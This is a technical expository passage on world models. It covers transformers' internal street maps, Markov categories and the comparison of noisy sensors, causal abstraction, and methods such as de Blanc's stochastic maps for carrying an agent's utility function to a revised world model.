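The figures in the second column are rounded, and no model was perfect. A simple classifier could also identify the current intersection from the models' internal activations in more than 90% of cases. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations. The low scores also matched poor handling of detours. The shortest-path model produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours, but only 6% of the time when the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 51% of the time when they replaced 75% of its turns.

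The contrast was similar in the board game Othello, where a model trained on synthetic games did well on both tests and one trained on championship games did poorly. GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle but scored only 0.21 on the compression test.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the taxi models were far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and found a faithful map. They could decode 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test the streets, they inserted the model's representation of an intersection, gave the model a move, and checked which intersection's representation grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the streets and in the top five for 93.3%. The model also uses this map. When they changed its encoded position to an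 intersection next to the destination, its next move was usually the one that leads from that intersection to the destination.

The errors were traced to how the model tracks its current position. The representations of thousands of intersections overlap in a small part of the network's activation space. On long rides that are still far from their destination, which hardly ever occur in the training data, the position signal weakens, and interference from other intersections can make the model output an illegal turn. Strengthening the signal or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely.

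A model can get a low compression score even when it has merged two histories correctly, if it makes errors later. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the model had the correct shared intersection after both routes. They then kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, which made the continuations longer. The score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, even though the model's position after both routes was still correct in 99.8% of cases.

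Both findings can be true. The taxi model isn't behaviorally equivalent to the street map, because some continuations distinguish them, and a driver who follows its directions would eventually notice. Its internal states can still represent the map accurately. Anyone relying on the model's routes needs the behavioral test, but finding out what the model has learned also requires examining its internal states.

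A model may also group states more coarsely than the automaton does. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests for this by repeatedly fitting a trained model to small artificial datasets and checking whether the functions it learns respect the states of a proposed world model. Beckmann and colleagues report that the paper found that models tend to group states with the same legal next moves. In the taxi model, intersections with the same legal next moves have similar representations, although the model can still tell them apart. As a result, many position errors are harmless, because a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is usually legal at the true one.

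A transformer can look up earlier items whenever it needs them, so ordinary training doesn't require it to summarize the past in a single state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a second training task to next-item prediction, in which a small network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next item. The paper proves that if the model performs both tasks perfectly, its internal state contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. The state may also contain more, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the smallest model. In the paper's experiments, the added task produced more compact representations and better results on world-modeling and planning benchmarks than next-item prediction alone.

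## Comparing two noisy sensors with Markov categories

Two sensors can read the same hidden bit with different error rates. A function can turn a thermometer's degrees into "warm" or "cold", but turning an accurate sensor's readings into those of a less accurate one requires a random map, which adds noise. *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels* (Fritz, 2019) developed a general theory of such maps, building on work by Peter Golubtsov and by Kenta Cho and Bart Jacobs.

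### Random processes as arrows

In a Markov category, an arrow f: X → Y represents a process that takes an input from X and produces a possibly random output in Y. We can compose arrows or run them side by side, so f: X → Y and g: A → B give f ⊗ g: X ⊗ A → Y ⊗ B. An object I stands for having no input or no output. Each object X also has an arrow copy: X → X ⊗ X, which outputs its input twice, and an arrow X → I, which discards it. These arrows satisfy a few equations. For example, copying a value and discarding one copy changes nothing, and running a process and discarding its output is the same as discarding its input.

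The simplest probabilistic example is FinStoch. Its objects are finite sets, and an arrow f: X → Y gives the probability f(y | x) of each output y for each input x. Composition sums the probabilities over all intermediate values, a discrete version of the integral that combines two steps of a Markov process.

An arrow from I to X is a probability distribution on X, and one step of a Markov chain is an arrow from its set of states to itself.

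An arrow f is deterministic if copying its output gives the same result as copying its input and running f on each copy:

copy ∘ f = (f ⊗ f) ∘ copy.

A fair coin toss fails this test because copying its result gives two heads or two tails, while two separate tosses differ half the time. In FinStoch, the left side gives the pair (y, y) probability f(y | x), and the right side gives it f(y | x)². The two probabilities are equal for all x and y only if every f(y | x) is 0 or 1.

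Suppose now that f: A → X ⊗ Y has two outputs. A conditional of f is an arrow c: X ⊗ A → Y that lets us produce x first and y afterward:

f(x, y | a) = f(x | a) · c(y | x, a).

If we draw a parameter from a prior distribution and read it with a sensor, Bayes' rule gives the conditional from the reading back to the parameter. Conditionals are unique only up to almost-sure equality, since a conditional c can give any distribution after an x with probability 0. Two arrows f and g from X to Y are almost surely equal for a distribution p on X if they give the same joint distribution when we draw x from p, copy it, and apply f or g to one copy. In FinStoch this means that p(x) · f(y | x) = p(x) · g(y | x), so f and g agree wherever p(x) > 0.

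Fritz works out several other examples.

| Category | Objects | Arrows | Do conditionals always exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinStoch | finite sets | tables of probabilities | yes |
| Stoch | measurable spaces | Markov kernels | no |
| BorelStoch | Polish spaces with their Borel sets | Markov kernels | yes |
| Gauss | the spaces Rⁿ | linear maps with added Gaussian noise | yes |

There is also a Markov category without probabilities, whose arrows specify only which outputs are possible for each input.

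### Three sensors for one bit

Let Θ = {0, 1} be the set of values of a hidden bit. One sensor misreads the bit 10% of the time and another misreads it 26% of the time, whatever the bit's value. A third, one-sided sensor always reads a 1 correctly but reports 1 for 30% of 0s.

A sensor f: Θ → X is more informative than a sensor g: Θ → Y if some arrow c: X → Y satisfies c ∘ f = g. The arrow c is called a garbling. It may add noise to the reading, but it has no access to the bit itself. To get the 26% sensor from the 10% sensor, we flip each reading with probability 0.2. The result is wrong if the original reading was wrong and we kept it, or if it was right and we flipped it:

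0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26.

No garbling turns the 26% sensor into the 10% sensor. The probability of reporting 1 is higher when the bit is 1 than when it is 0, by 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 for the 26% sensor and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the 10% sensor. A garbling c multiplies this difference by c(1 | 1) − c(1 | 0), which lies between −1 and 1, so it can never increase the difference's absolute value.

The same argument shows that we can't get the 10% sensor from the one-sided sensor, whose difference is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. We can't get the one-sided sensor from the 10% sensor either. When the bit is 1, the 10% sensor can report either 0 or 1, but the one-sided sensor never reports 0. The garbling would therefore have to turn both readings into 1, but the one-sided sensor reports 0 for 70% of 0s.

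Which of these two sensors is better depends on the goal. Suppose both values of the bit are equally likely. If the goal is only to guess the bit, the 10% sensor gives the right answer 90% of the time and the one-sided sensor 85% of the time. Now suppose the penalty is 100 for treating a 1 as a 0 and 1 for treating a 0 as a 1. With the 10% sensor, it is best to ignore the reading and always assume a 1, for an average penalty of 0.5. With the one-sided sensor, one can trust a reading of 0, which lowers the average penalty to 0.15. The 10% sensor is at least as good as the 26% sensor for every goal of this kind, because anyone who has the 10% sensor can use it to simulate the 26% one.

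*Representable Markov Categories and Comparison of Statistical Experiments in Categorical Probability* (Fritz, Gonda and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two tests for metal rods. Safe rods pass an oscillation test with probability 0.96 and faulty rods with probability 0.6. For a test with a hanging weight, the probabilities are 0.72 and 0.45. Failing a random quarter of the rods that pass the oscillation test gives exactly the pass probabilities of the weight test, so the oscillation test is more informative. The comparison matters because either test may damage the rod and make a second result unreliable.

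If both sensors can be used together, the less informative one may still help. After the 10% sensor reports 1, the probability of a 1 is 0.9. If a 26% sensor with independent errors then reports 0, the probability falls to about 0.76.

### The Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem

We can also compare sensors by the beliefs they lead to. With even odds at the start, the probability that the bit is 1 changes as follows.

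| Sensor | After reading 0 | After reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% error | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 26% error | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| one-sided | 0 | about 0.77 |

The first two sensors give each reading half the time, and the one-sided sensor reports 1 with probability 0.65. Each sensor therefore produces a distribution over posteriors, the beliefs held after a reading. A dilation replaces each posterior with a random one whose mean is the original posterior. Suppose Θ is finite and the prior gives every value positive probability. The Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem then states that f is more informative than g exactly when some dilation turns g's distribution of posteriors into f's.

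For the first two sensors, the dilation replaces 0.74 by 0.9 with probability 0.8 and by 0.1 with probability 0.2. This preserves the mean, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The dilation replaces 0.26 by the same two values with the probabilities swapped. The 10% and one-sided sensors are incomparable because 0 is not a weighted average of 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.9 is not a weighted average of 0 and 0.77.

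To prove the theorem, suppose first that a garbling turns f's reading x into g's reading y. Once we know x, y gives no further information about the parameter. The posterior after y is therefore the average of the posteriors after the readings x that could have produced y, weighted by their probabilities given y. The dilation we need replaces the posterior after y with the posterior after a random x drawn with those probabilities.

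Conversely, suppose a dilation turns g's posteriors into f's. Draw a posterior q from g's distribution, let the dilation turn it into p, and draw the parameter from p. Since p has mean q, the parameter has distribution q given q, just as it does for g. Once we know p, q gives no further information about the parameter, so we can use Bayes' rule to draw q from p alone. This gives a garbling from f's posteriors to g's. It also gives one from f to g, because a posterior contains everything that the reading reveals about the parameter. ∎

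Fritz and colleagues prove a version of the theorem using only the structure of a Markov category. They make two assumptions:

- The category has conditionals, so that Bayes' rule is available.
- Each object X has an object PX of distributions on X, with an arrow PX → X that samples from them. Every arrow A → X must come from exactly one deterministic arrow A → PX followed by sampling, and this correspondence must respect almost-sure equality.

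FinStoch fails the second condition, since even a two-element set has infinitely many distributions. BorelStoch satisfies both conditions, so the theorem applies to our sensors once we treat them as arrows in that category.

The general theorem fixes a prior and requires c ∘ f to equal g only almost surely. If Θ is finite or countable and the prior gives every value positive probability, the two are exactly equal. If Θ is uncountable, the garbling may have to depend on the prior. Fritz and colleagues adapt an example by David Blackwell and R. V. Ramamoorthi in which the parameter is a distribution over infinite sequences of a's and b's. The probability of an a at position n tends either to 1 or to 0 as n grows. One sensor outputs a sequence drawn from this distribution, and the other outputs the letter whose probability tends to 1. Given a prior, one can choose positions far enough along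 the sequence that, with probability 1, the letters there are eventually all the correct one. No single rule works for every parameter, so no garbling turns the first sensor into the second.

### From one reading to a sequence

The informativeness order compares what two sensors reveal about a shared parameter, while bisimulation compares only their outputs. Suppose a machine draws a new fair bit before each reading. With either the 10% or the 26% sensor, it outputs independent 0s and 1s with probability 1/2 each. The two machines are therefore behaviorally equivalent, although the 10% sensor reveals much more about the bit. A sensor that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as the 10% sensor, because swapping its 0s and 1s gives the 10% sensor. But if the bit is always 1, the 10% sensor outputs 1 with probability 0.9 and the 90% sensor does so with probability 0.1, so the machines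 are not equivalent.

The order also concerns a single reading, so it doesn't depend on how the bit changes over time. Bayesian filtering takes these changes into account when it updates a belief about the hidden state after every output. Suppose the bit switches with probability 0.1 after each reading of the 10% sensor. A first reading of 1 raises the probability that the bit is 1 from 0.5 to 0.9, and the possible switch then lowers it to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After the next reading and possible switch, the probability is about 0.88 if the reading was 1 and 0.37 if it was 0.

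*Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* (Virgo, 2023) describes this process as a construction on machines. A machine is unifilar if only its output is random, so that the current state, the input and the output determine the next state. The construction turns a machine with a set H of hidden states into a unifilar machine whose states are distributions on H. The new machine produces each output with the probability implied by its current belief, then updates that belief by Bayes' rule.

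Virgo's main theorem is that this construction is right adjoint to the functor that forgets that a machine is unifilar. So for any unifilar machine S, the homomorphisms from S to the machine of beliefs correspond one-to-one with the random maps from S to H that commute with the machines' steps. Each such homomorphism assigns every state of S a belief about H, so that the steps of S update the belief correctly.

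S can be much simpler than the set of all beliefs. If the bit never switches, it is enough to count how many more 1s than 0s the 10% sensor has reported, as with the two biased coins in the previous section. The Kalman filter similarly stores only the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution.

Bayes' rule doesn't determine the update after an output that has probability 0 under the current belief. If an observer is certain that the bit is 1 and will stay 1, but the one-sided sensor reports 0, the definition allows any new belief.

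Virgo proves that finitely supported distributions have a terminal unifilar machine, which plays the role of a final coalgebra. Its states are all the consistent ways to assign probabilities to sequences of outputs given the earlier inputs. In BorelStoch such a machine may not exist. For example, there is none for machines that respond to a real number with a random bit, because the measurable functions from R to [0, 1] do not form a suitable measurable space.

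If the sensors only observe the hidden state and don't affect it, the informativeness order extends to sequences of readings. No matter how the bit changes, garbling each reading of the 10% sensor separately gives a sequence of readings from the 26% sensor. The 10% sensor is therefore at least as useful for filtering.

### Causal abstraction

A causal model describes both what we observe and what happens when we intervene. It consists of a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are variables, and a mechanism for each variable. The mechanism is an arrow from the values of the variable's parents in the graph to its own values. An intervention do(X = x) replaces the mechanism of X with the fixed value x. A causal abstraction relates a detailed model to a coarser one so that interventions have matching effects.

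Suppose a room has two heaters, each independently on with probability 1/2. The room becomes warm with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 if zero, one or two heaters are on. A coarser model has a variable N for the number of heaters that are on, and gives the same three probabilities. Let τ map the heaters' settings to the value of N. For any settings we choose, the detailed model gives the same probability of warmth as the coarse model gives for the corresponding value of N, so the abstraction is exact.

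Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, express the general condition as

τ ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ.

Here Q_H is a query to the high-level model, such as the distribution of its outputs after an intervention on some variables, and Q_L is the matching low-level query. This makes τ a natural transformation between the queries of the two models. Lorenz and Tull show that many earlier definitions of causal abstraction are special cases. The equation has the same form as the homomorphism square, but it must also hold for interventions that never happen when the system runs by itself.

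In one example, 99 people vote on a petition after a campaign chooses which of two advertisements to run. Instead of individual votes, the coarse model records the number of supporters in each of three groups of 33 and whether the total exceeds 49. The abstraction is exact even if the voters respond differently to the advertisements, because the coarse model keeps the background variables that determine each response.

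Suppose the first heater is stronger than the second. The room becomes warm with probability 0.6 if only the first is on and 0.4 if only the second is on, while the coarse model still gives 0.5. Its error depends on which heater we turn on to carry out the intervention do(N = 1). *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) makes this choice part of the abstraction through an intervention kernel, which assigns to each high-level intervention a distribution over low-level ones. The coarse model is still exact if we choose the heater at random, but it is only approximate if we always choose the first, because the true probability is then 0.6.

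Rischel and Weichwald measure the error of an abstraction with the Jensen–Shannon distance. If a fair coin toss decides which of two distributions a value is drawn from, and the value gives J bits of information about the toss, the distance between the distributions is √J. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, it is about 0.085. The error is the largest such distance over all high-level interventions, including doing nothing. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) also uses the worst case, and calls an abstraction consistent if its error is zero.

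If the abstraction from M to M′ has error e and the one from M′ to M″ has error e′, the combined abstraction has error at most e + e′. Replacing the predictions of M″ with translated predictions of M′ changes them by at most e′. Replacing M′ with M inside the same translation then changes them by at most e, because applying a further random map never increases the Jensen–Shannon distance. The bound follows from the triangle inequality.

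The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of the difference between distributions, doesn't have this property. Rischel and Weichwald consider two air conditioners that affect the temperature of a room, and remove their influence from the model one at a time. With both set to 100, the divergences for the two steps are 0.22 and 0.39, but the divergence for the whole simplification is 1.52. By their own measure, the errors are 0.2 and 0.22 for the steps and 0.37 overall. They also construct cases in which the divergences for both steps are as small as we like and the overall divergence is as large as we like.

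The Jensen–Shannon distance doesn't require a distance between outcomes, which is convenient when nobody knows yet what the model is for. But it ignores how close two different outcomes are. The Kantorovich distance accounts for this, and errors measured with it also add up if the maps between models are nonexpansive.

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) distinguishes two reasons for merging values of a variable. Its main definition merges values that have the same effect on the variable's children in the graph. Under this definition, the settings "only the first heater" and "only the second heater" cannot be merged when the heaters differ in strength. Reversing the direction of the natural transformation gives a second definition, which merges values that respond in the same way to the variable's parents. This one allows the two settings to be merged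 if, for example, a thermostat determines how many heaters turn on and chance determines which. The number of heaters that are on then gives as much information about the thermostat as their individual settings do.

A coarse model can also leave out a variable, but Englberger and Dhami don't allow this if the variable has arrows to two others. Suppose a coin toss Z determines both X and Y, so that they always agree. Without Z, X and Y depend on separate tosses and agree only half the time. If Z depends deterministically on earlier variables, the model can compute it separately for X and Y, because copying the output of a deterministic process is the same as running the process twice on the same input. Lorenz and Tull give an example of this kind in which the abstraction without Z is exact.

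According to Lorenz and Tull, Englberger and Dhami's main definition needs a correction, and the corrected version is a special case of their own mechanism-level abstraction. Mechanism-level abstraction requires a translation for each mechanism as well as for the queries. The petition example satisfies this stronger condition, but some exact abstractions don't, and Lorenz and Tull leave open whether all those of practical interest do.

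When the detailed model is a neural network, it may be impractical to check every possible intervention on its internal variables. Researchers can instead use interchange interventions, which set internal variables only to values that the network produces on some input. An abstraction that passes this weaker test may still fail for internal values that no input produces.

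## A robot in a corridor that is longer than it believed

De Blanc's procedure for carrying a goal from an old world model to a new one is also based on random maps between models. His example is a robot that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it moves into an end wall. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The robot's goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. Intuitively, it should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that it might instead stop one cell short, because the corridor is longer than expected.

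### The two corridors as matrices

In de Blanc's finite-state models, the agent's action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state determines the probabilities of the sensor readings. If X is the set of states, S the set of readings and M the set of actions, such a model is a coalgebra of type D(S) × D(X)^M. It consists of one transition matrix T^x for each action x and one output matrix A. Column j of T^x is the probability distribution over next states after action x in state j, and column j of A is the distribution over readings in state j.

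The old model O₀ has four states:

```
 T₀ (left)     T₀ (right)    A₀
 1 1 0 0       0 0 0 0       1 0 0 0   left end
 0 0 1 0       1 0 0 0       0 1 1 0   neither
 0 0 0 1       0 1 0 0       0 0 0 1   right end
 0 0 0 0       0 0 1 1
```

The new model O₁ has five:

```
 T₁ (left)     T₁ (right)    A₁
 1 1 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0     1 0 0 0 0   left end
 0 0 1 0 0     1 0 0 0 0     0 1 1 1 0   neither
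 0 0 0 1 0     0 1 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 1   right end
 0 0 0 0 1     0 0 1 0 0
 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 1 1
```

The old utility function U is 1 at old cell 4 and 0 elsewhere.

### The maps and the score

To give each new state a utility, de Blanc looks for a stochastic map φ from O₁ to O₀. It sends each new state y to a distribution over old states, and the new utility is the average of the old one:

(U ∘ φ)(y) = the sum over old states x of φ(x | y) · U(x).

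The paper sets three requirements for φ:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone has labeled their states.
2. If the models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism.
3. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism.

The third requirement matters most in practice. Both models describe the same reality, so de Blanc expects them to resemble each other.

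Since isomorphisms have inverses, the procedure also looks for a stochastic map from O₀ to O₁. De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, but it need not be an inverse, so we call it ψ. Each model should be able to simulate the other. To predict the result of a move in the new corridor, we translate the current cell with φ, make the move in the old corridor, and translate the result back with ψ. The prediction ψT₀^xφ should be close to T₁^x, and φT₁^xψ should be close to T₀^x. The sensor readings should also agree, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁ψ to A₀.

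Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is the sum of p(i) · ln(p(i)/q(i)) over all outcomes i. For matrices, D(P‖Q) adds the divergences of the columns. The procedure chooses φ and ψ to minimize

Σₓ D(T₁^x ‖ ψT₀^xφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀^x ‖ φT₁^xψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

The formula printed in the paper has ψA₀φ and φA₁ψ in the sensor terms. These products are undefined because A₀ and A₁ each have three rows, while multiplying on the left by ψ requires four and by φ requires five. The version above follows the paper's verbal description.

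### The reported result

De Blanc ran a hill-climbing program, which repeatedly makes small changes that lower the score, from random starting maps. Ten runs found several local optima. The best maps were:

```
 φ                         ψ
 1  0  0      0  0         1  0.014  0.001  0
 0  1  0.503  0  0         0  0.715  0      0
 0  0  0.496  1  0         0  0.270  0.283  0
 0  0  0      0  1         0  0      0.715  0
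                           0  0      0      1
```

The map φ sends each end cell of the new corridor to the matching end cell of the old one. It sends new cell 2 to old cell 2, new cell 4 to old cell 3, and the middle cell to old cells 2 and 3 with probability about one half each. The translated utility is therefore 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as one would expect.

De Blanc observes that φψ and ψφ are both close to identity matrices, so translating there and back nearly recovers the original state. This description fits the old corridor, where each middle cell returns to itself with probability at least 0.85. It fits the new corridor less well, because the middle cell returns to itself with probability only 0.276 and lands on each neighbor with probability about 0.36. One printed entry of φψ, 0.137, should be about 0.001, since its column otherwise sums to more than 1.

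The old model's predictions of single moves are even weaker. The table gives the probability that this model, used through the two maps, assigns to the correct next cell in the new corridor.

| Starting cell | After moving left | After moving right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.715 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.283 |
| 3 | 0.355 | 0.360 |
| 4 | 0.270 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.715 | 1 |

For example, when the robot moves right from cell 2, it reaches cell 3, but the prediction is cell 4 with probability 0.715.

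### No two cells behave alike

No cell of the old corridor is exactly bisimilar to any cell of the new one. Both corridors are deterministic, so bisimilar cells would have to give the same reading after every sequence of moves. They would therefore need the same distance to the left end and the same distance to the right end, but these two distances always add up to 3 in the old corridor and 4 in the new one. For example, moving three cells left from the right end gives the reading "left end" in the old corridor and "neither" in the new one.

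Random maps don't make an exact match possible either. Liu and Li (2026), in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, give the condition for a soft homomorphism, a stochastic version of the homomorphism square. If the actions stay the same, it requires φT₁^x = T₀^xφ, and the reward in each state must be the average reward of its translation, which is also how de Blanc translates utility. If the readings must also agree exactly, φ has to send the new right end to the old right end with certainty, and the readings again differ after three moves left. The translation of the robot's goal therefore depends entirely on the approximation.

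This is the usual situation. Geiger (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains*, notes that for a fixed way of merging states, the chains that remain Markov after merging form a set of measure zero.

De Blanc's score is also stricter than bisimulation when an exact reduction exists. In the three-state chain from the first section, a homomorphism merges a and b into u, but the score still depends on how well the small model predicts whether the chain will be in a or b. The chain can move from a to b and from b to a, but it cannot stay in either state. Translating u back as a or b with probability one half each gives a score of ln 2, or about 0.69. No choice of maps gives a score of 0, because the large chain's transition matrix has rank 3 and a prediction that passes through two states has rank at most 2. So the score measures closeness to an isomorphism, as de Blanc intended,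 and it penalizes a new model for omitting distinctions that no observer could detect.

*Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation via Information Bottleneck* (Geiger, Petrov and colleagues, 2013) avoids this penalty when comparing a Markov chain with a smaller one. It expands the small chain back to the original states by dividing the probability of each merged state according to the large chain's transitions from the current state. In the example, this sends a to b and b to a, so the divergence is 0. The paper leaves open how to do the same for stochastic maps such as φ.

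### Another translation with the same score

Every move and reading in the corridors has only one correct result, so each column adds −ln p to the score, where p is the probability the approximation gives that result. There are 18 terms for moves and 9 for readings, so we can check the score by hand. The reported maps score 6.88. A more symmetric version, in the second column of the table below, scores 6.79. The third column shows a different local optimum.

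| From | Middle cell divided | Cell 4 divided |
|---|---|---|
| new 1 | old 1 | old 1 |
| new 2 | old 2 | old 2 |
| new 3 | old 2 or 3, ½ each | old 3 |
| new 4 | old 3 | old 3 or 4, ½ each |
| new 5 | old 4 | old 4 |
| old 1 | new 1 | new 1 |
| old 2 | new 2 (0.71) or 3 (0.29) | new 2 |
| old 3 | new 3 (0.29) or 4 (0.71) | new 3 (0.71) or 4 (0.29) |
| old 4 | new 5 | new 4 (0.29) or 5 (0.71) |

The two pairs of maps have exactly the same score. With b = 0.71 and c = 0.29, the 27 probabilities multiply in both cases to

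b⁶c²(c + b/2)²/4 ≈ 0.00112,

and −ln 0.00112 is about 6.79. By symmetry, a third pair, which divides new cell 2 between old cells 1 and 2, ties with them. The solutions differ in where they put the extra cell.

The choice affects the goal. If φ divides cell 4, that cell has utility ½ instead of 0. The robot still ranks the right end highest, but it is indifferent between standing in cell 4 for certain and a coin toss between the two ends. With the reported maps, it would prefer the coin toss.

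The tie also depends on giving moves and readings equal weight, which de Blanc doesn't justify. The maps that divide the middle cell predict every reading correctly, while those that divide cell 4 predict moves better and readings worse. Giving readings slightly more weight would therefore favor dividing the middle cell, and giving them slightly less would favor dividing cell 4. Without the sensor terms, we can lower the score to 5.02 by sending both cell 4 and cell 5 to the old right end. Stopping one cell short of the end would then meet the robot's goal as well as reaching the end. The intuitive answer therefore comes more from the sensor than from the structure of the corridor.

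### Zero probabilities

The divergence is infinite if the approximation gives probability 0 to something that can happen, so Geiger and colleagues define their divergence rate only for approximations that never do this. In the corridor, the divergence is always infinite if the maps in both directions are ordinary functions, because a function from the four old cells reaches at most four of the five new ones, and each of the five is the correct result of some move. At least one of the maps must therefore be random, whatever the goal is.

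A small change to the sensor shows how this can affect utilities. Suppose that in the new model, the sensor also shows "neither" 30% of the time at the right end. If φ sends the new right end to the old one with certainty, the score is infinite, because the old sensor never makes this mistake. The sensor term for this cell is smallest when φ assigns probability 0.7 to the old right end and a total of 0.3 to the old middle cells. That would reduce the utility of standing at the right end to 0.7, although the robot has learned only that its sensor is unreliable.

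If the new model allows a reading that no state of the old model produces, every φ has an infinite score and the procedure can't rank them. This could easily happen, since an observation that the old model ruled out is a good reason to replace that model. Giving every reading a small probability in every old state makes the scores finite.

### Objections and limits

The choice of divergence is open to question because it isn't symmetric and ignores how far off a wrong prediction is. It penalizes missing the correct cell by one as much as missing it by three. Behavioral pseudometrics account for this distance because, for Markov chains, they are optimal transport distances, as *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) points out. De Blanc's score also counts every state equally. The divergence rate that Geiger and colleagues use weights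 each state by how often the chain visits it, so errors in rarely visited states have little effect.

Another objection is that the agent shouldn't have to construct φ from the two models alone. The evidence that leads it to a new model often shows how the old states relate to the new ones. Relativity, for example, came with rules for converting velocities. It seems right to separate finding the correspondence from translating the goal, as this objection does, and the tied solutions support this. A robot that remembers where its old map went wrong may know where the extra cell belongs, but the score doesn't use this information.

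U ∘ φ could also be too coarse. If a line of 10 positions turns out to have 100, and φ sends each block of ten to one old position, utility rises only between blocks, and an agent that wants to move right has no reason to move within one. Because φ is stochastic, it can smooth out these steps. In the corridor, if the old utilities are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the new ones are 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4. But the new utilities are averages of the old ones, so they cannot exceed the largest old utility. An agent that wants to be as far as possible from the left end would therefore value the new right end no more than the old one.

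Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits de Blanc with first defining the problem but argues that it is several problems, which need different methods. Some changes of model come with bridge laws, which connect a category in one theory to a category in the other, as when physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules. In other cases one category corresponds to many, or the two theories have no common measure. The corridor is an easy case by this standard because both models are rows of cells. It provides little evidence about de Blanc's example of an agent moving from classical to quantum physics.

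De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and intends it to open the discussion. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes De Blanc's paper as a preliminary attempt and asks which changes to a model leave its answers the same. The method requires too much computation for large models. The two corridors already require 31 independent probabilities, and two models with 1,000 states each would require about two million. De Blanc leaves continuous models to future work, along with models whose time steps differ in length and agents whose sensors or motors change. With new sensors, A₀φ and A₁ would describe different sets of readings, and the terms that decided the robot's goal would no longer be defined.

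In practice, de Blanc would have programmers specify a family of possible models and translate the utility function to all of them before turning the agent on. As an alternative, he suggests a single model in which the programmers give utilities for only some of the states and the agent has to generalize to the rest.

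## Three proposals for mapping one world model onto another

De Blanc's procedure finds a translation between two models by minimizing a score. Later proposals begin with conditions that a good translation should meet. Two of them were on the program of an online summit that the Topos Institute, a center for applied category theory, held in May 2021 for category theorists and AI safety researchers. According to the institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021), Stuart Armstrong spoke on "generalised models" and John Wentworth on an account of abstraction that later led to "natural latents".

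In *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, Hirsh recalls that when safety researchers posed a problem, category theorists tended to question the concepts in it. A remark about controlling AI, for example, might lead them to ask whether a thermostat controls a room's temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh sympathized with the category theorists but did not hear them offer tools for the original problem.

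### Generalised models

Armstrong's *Generalised models as a category* (2021) describes a model by a set of features and a probability distribution Q. Each feature has a name and a set of possible values. A possible world specifies which values each feature takes, and a feature may take several values or none. For example, a room's temperature has no value if the room doesn't exist. Q may be defined on only some sets of worlds, and its total need not be 1.

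Armstrong's standard example is the ideal gas law. In a small version, pressure P and volume V are whole numbers from 1 to 4, and temperature T equals P × V. Sixteen worlds obey the law, and Q gives each probability 1/16. A world that breaks the law, such as P = 2, V = 3 and T = 5, has probability 0. The model therefore contains the law only through the probabilities it assigns to worlds.

A morphism between two models is a relation r between their worlds. For a set E of worlds, let r(E) be the set of all worlds related to a member of E. The relation has to satisfy

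Q₀(E) ≤ Q₁(r(E)) and Q₁(E′) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(E′))

for all sets E of worlds in the first model and E′ in the second. Armstrong thinks of probability as flowing between related worlds, and the inequalities ensure that none of it gets lost.

Suppose one model of the gas records only its pressure and another only its temperature. Each pressure has probability 1/4. Temperature 4 has probability 3/16, because it can arise as 1 × 4, 2 × 2 or 4 × 1. If we relate a pressure to every temperature it can produce at some volume, the relation is a morphism.

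Armstrong proves that every morphism between finite models has an underlying model, which combines the features of both. This underlying model is a coupling of Q₀ and Q₁, meaning a joint distribution on pairs of related worlds whose marginals are Q₀ and Q₁. With its two projections, it forms a span like those that define bisimulations. But the span doesn't have to match transitions, because generalised models have no step function. They can represent time only as one of the features.

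The underlying model need not be unique. In the gas example, we can get one by forgetting the volume, which gives each pair of a pressure and a temperature it can produce probability 1/16. We get another by changing four of these probabilities:

| | T = 2 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| P = 1 | from 1/16 to 2/16 | from 1/16 to 0 |
| P = 2 | from 1/16 to 0 | from 1/16 to 2/16 |

The rows and columns still have the same sums, so both joint distributions belong to the same morphism, but they translate a goal differently. If an agent wants the temperature to be 4, the original distribution makes it indifferent between pressures 1 and 2, since each gives that temperature with probability 1/4. Under the altered distribution, pressure 1 never gives that temperature, and pressure 2 gives it with probability 1/2.

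### Imperfect morphisms

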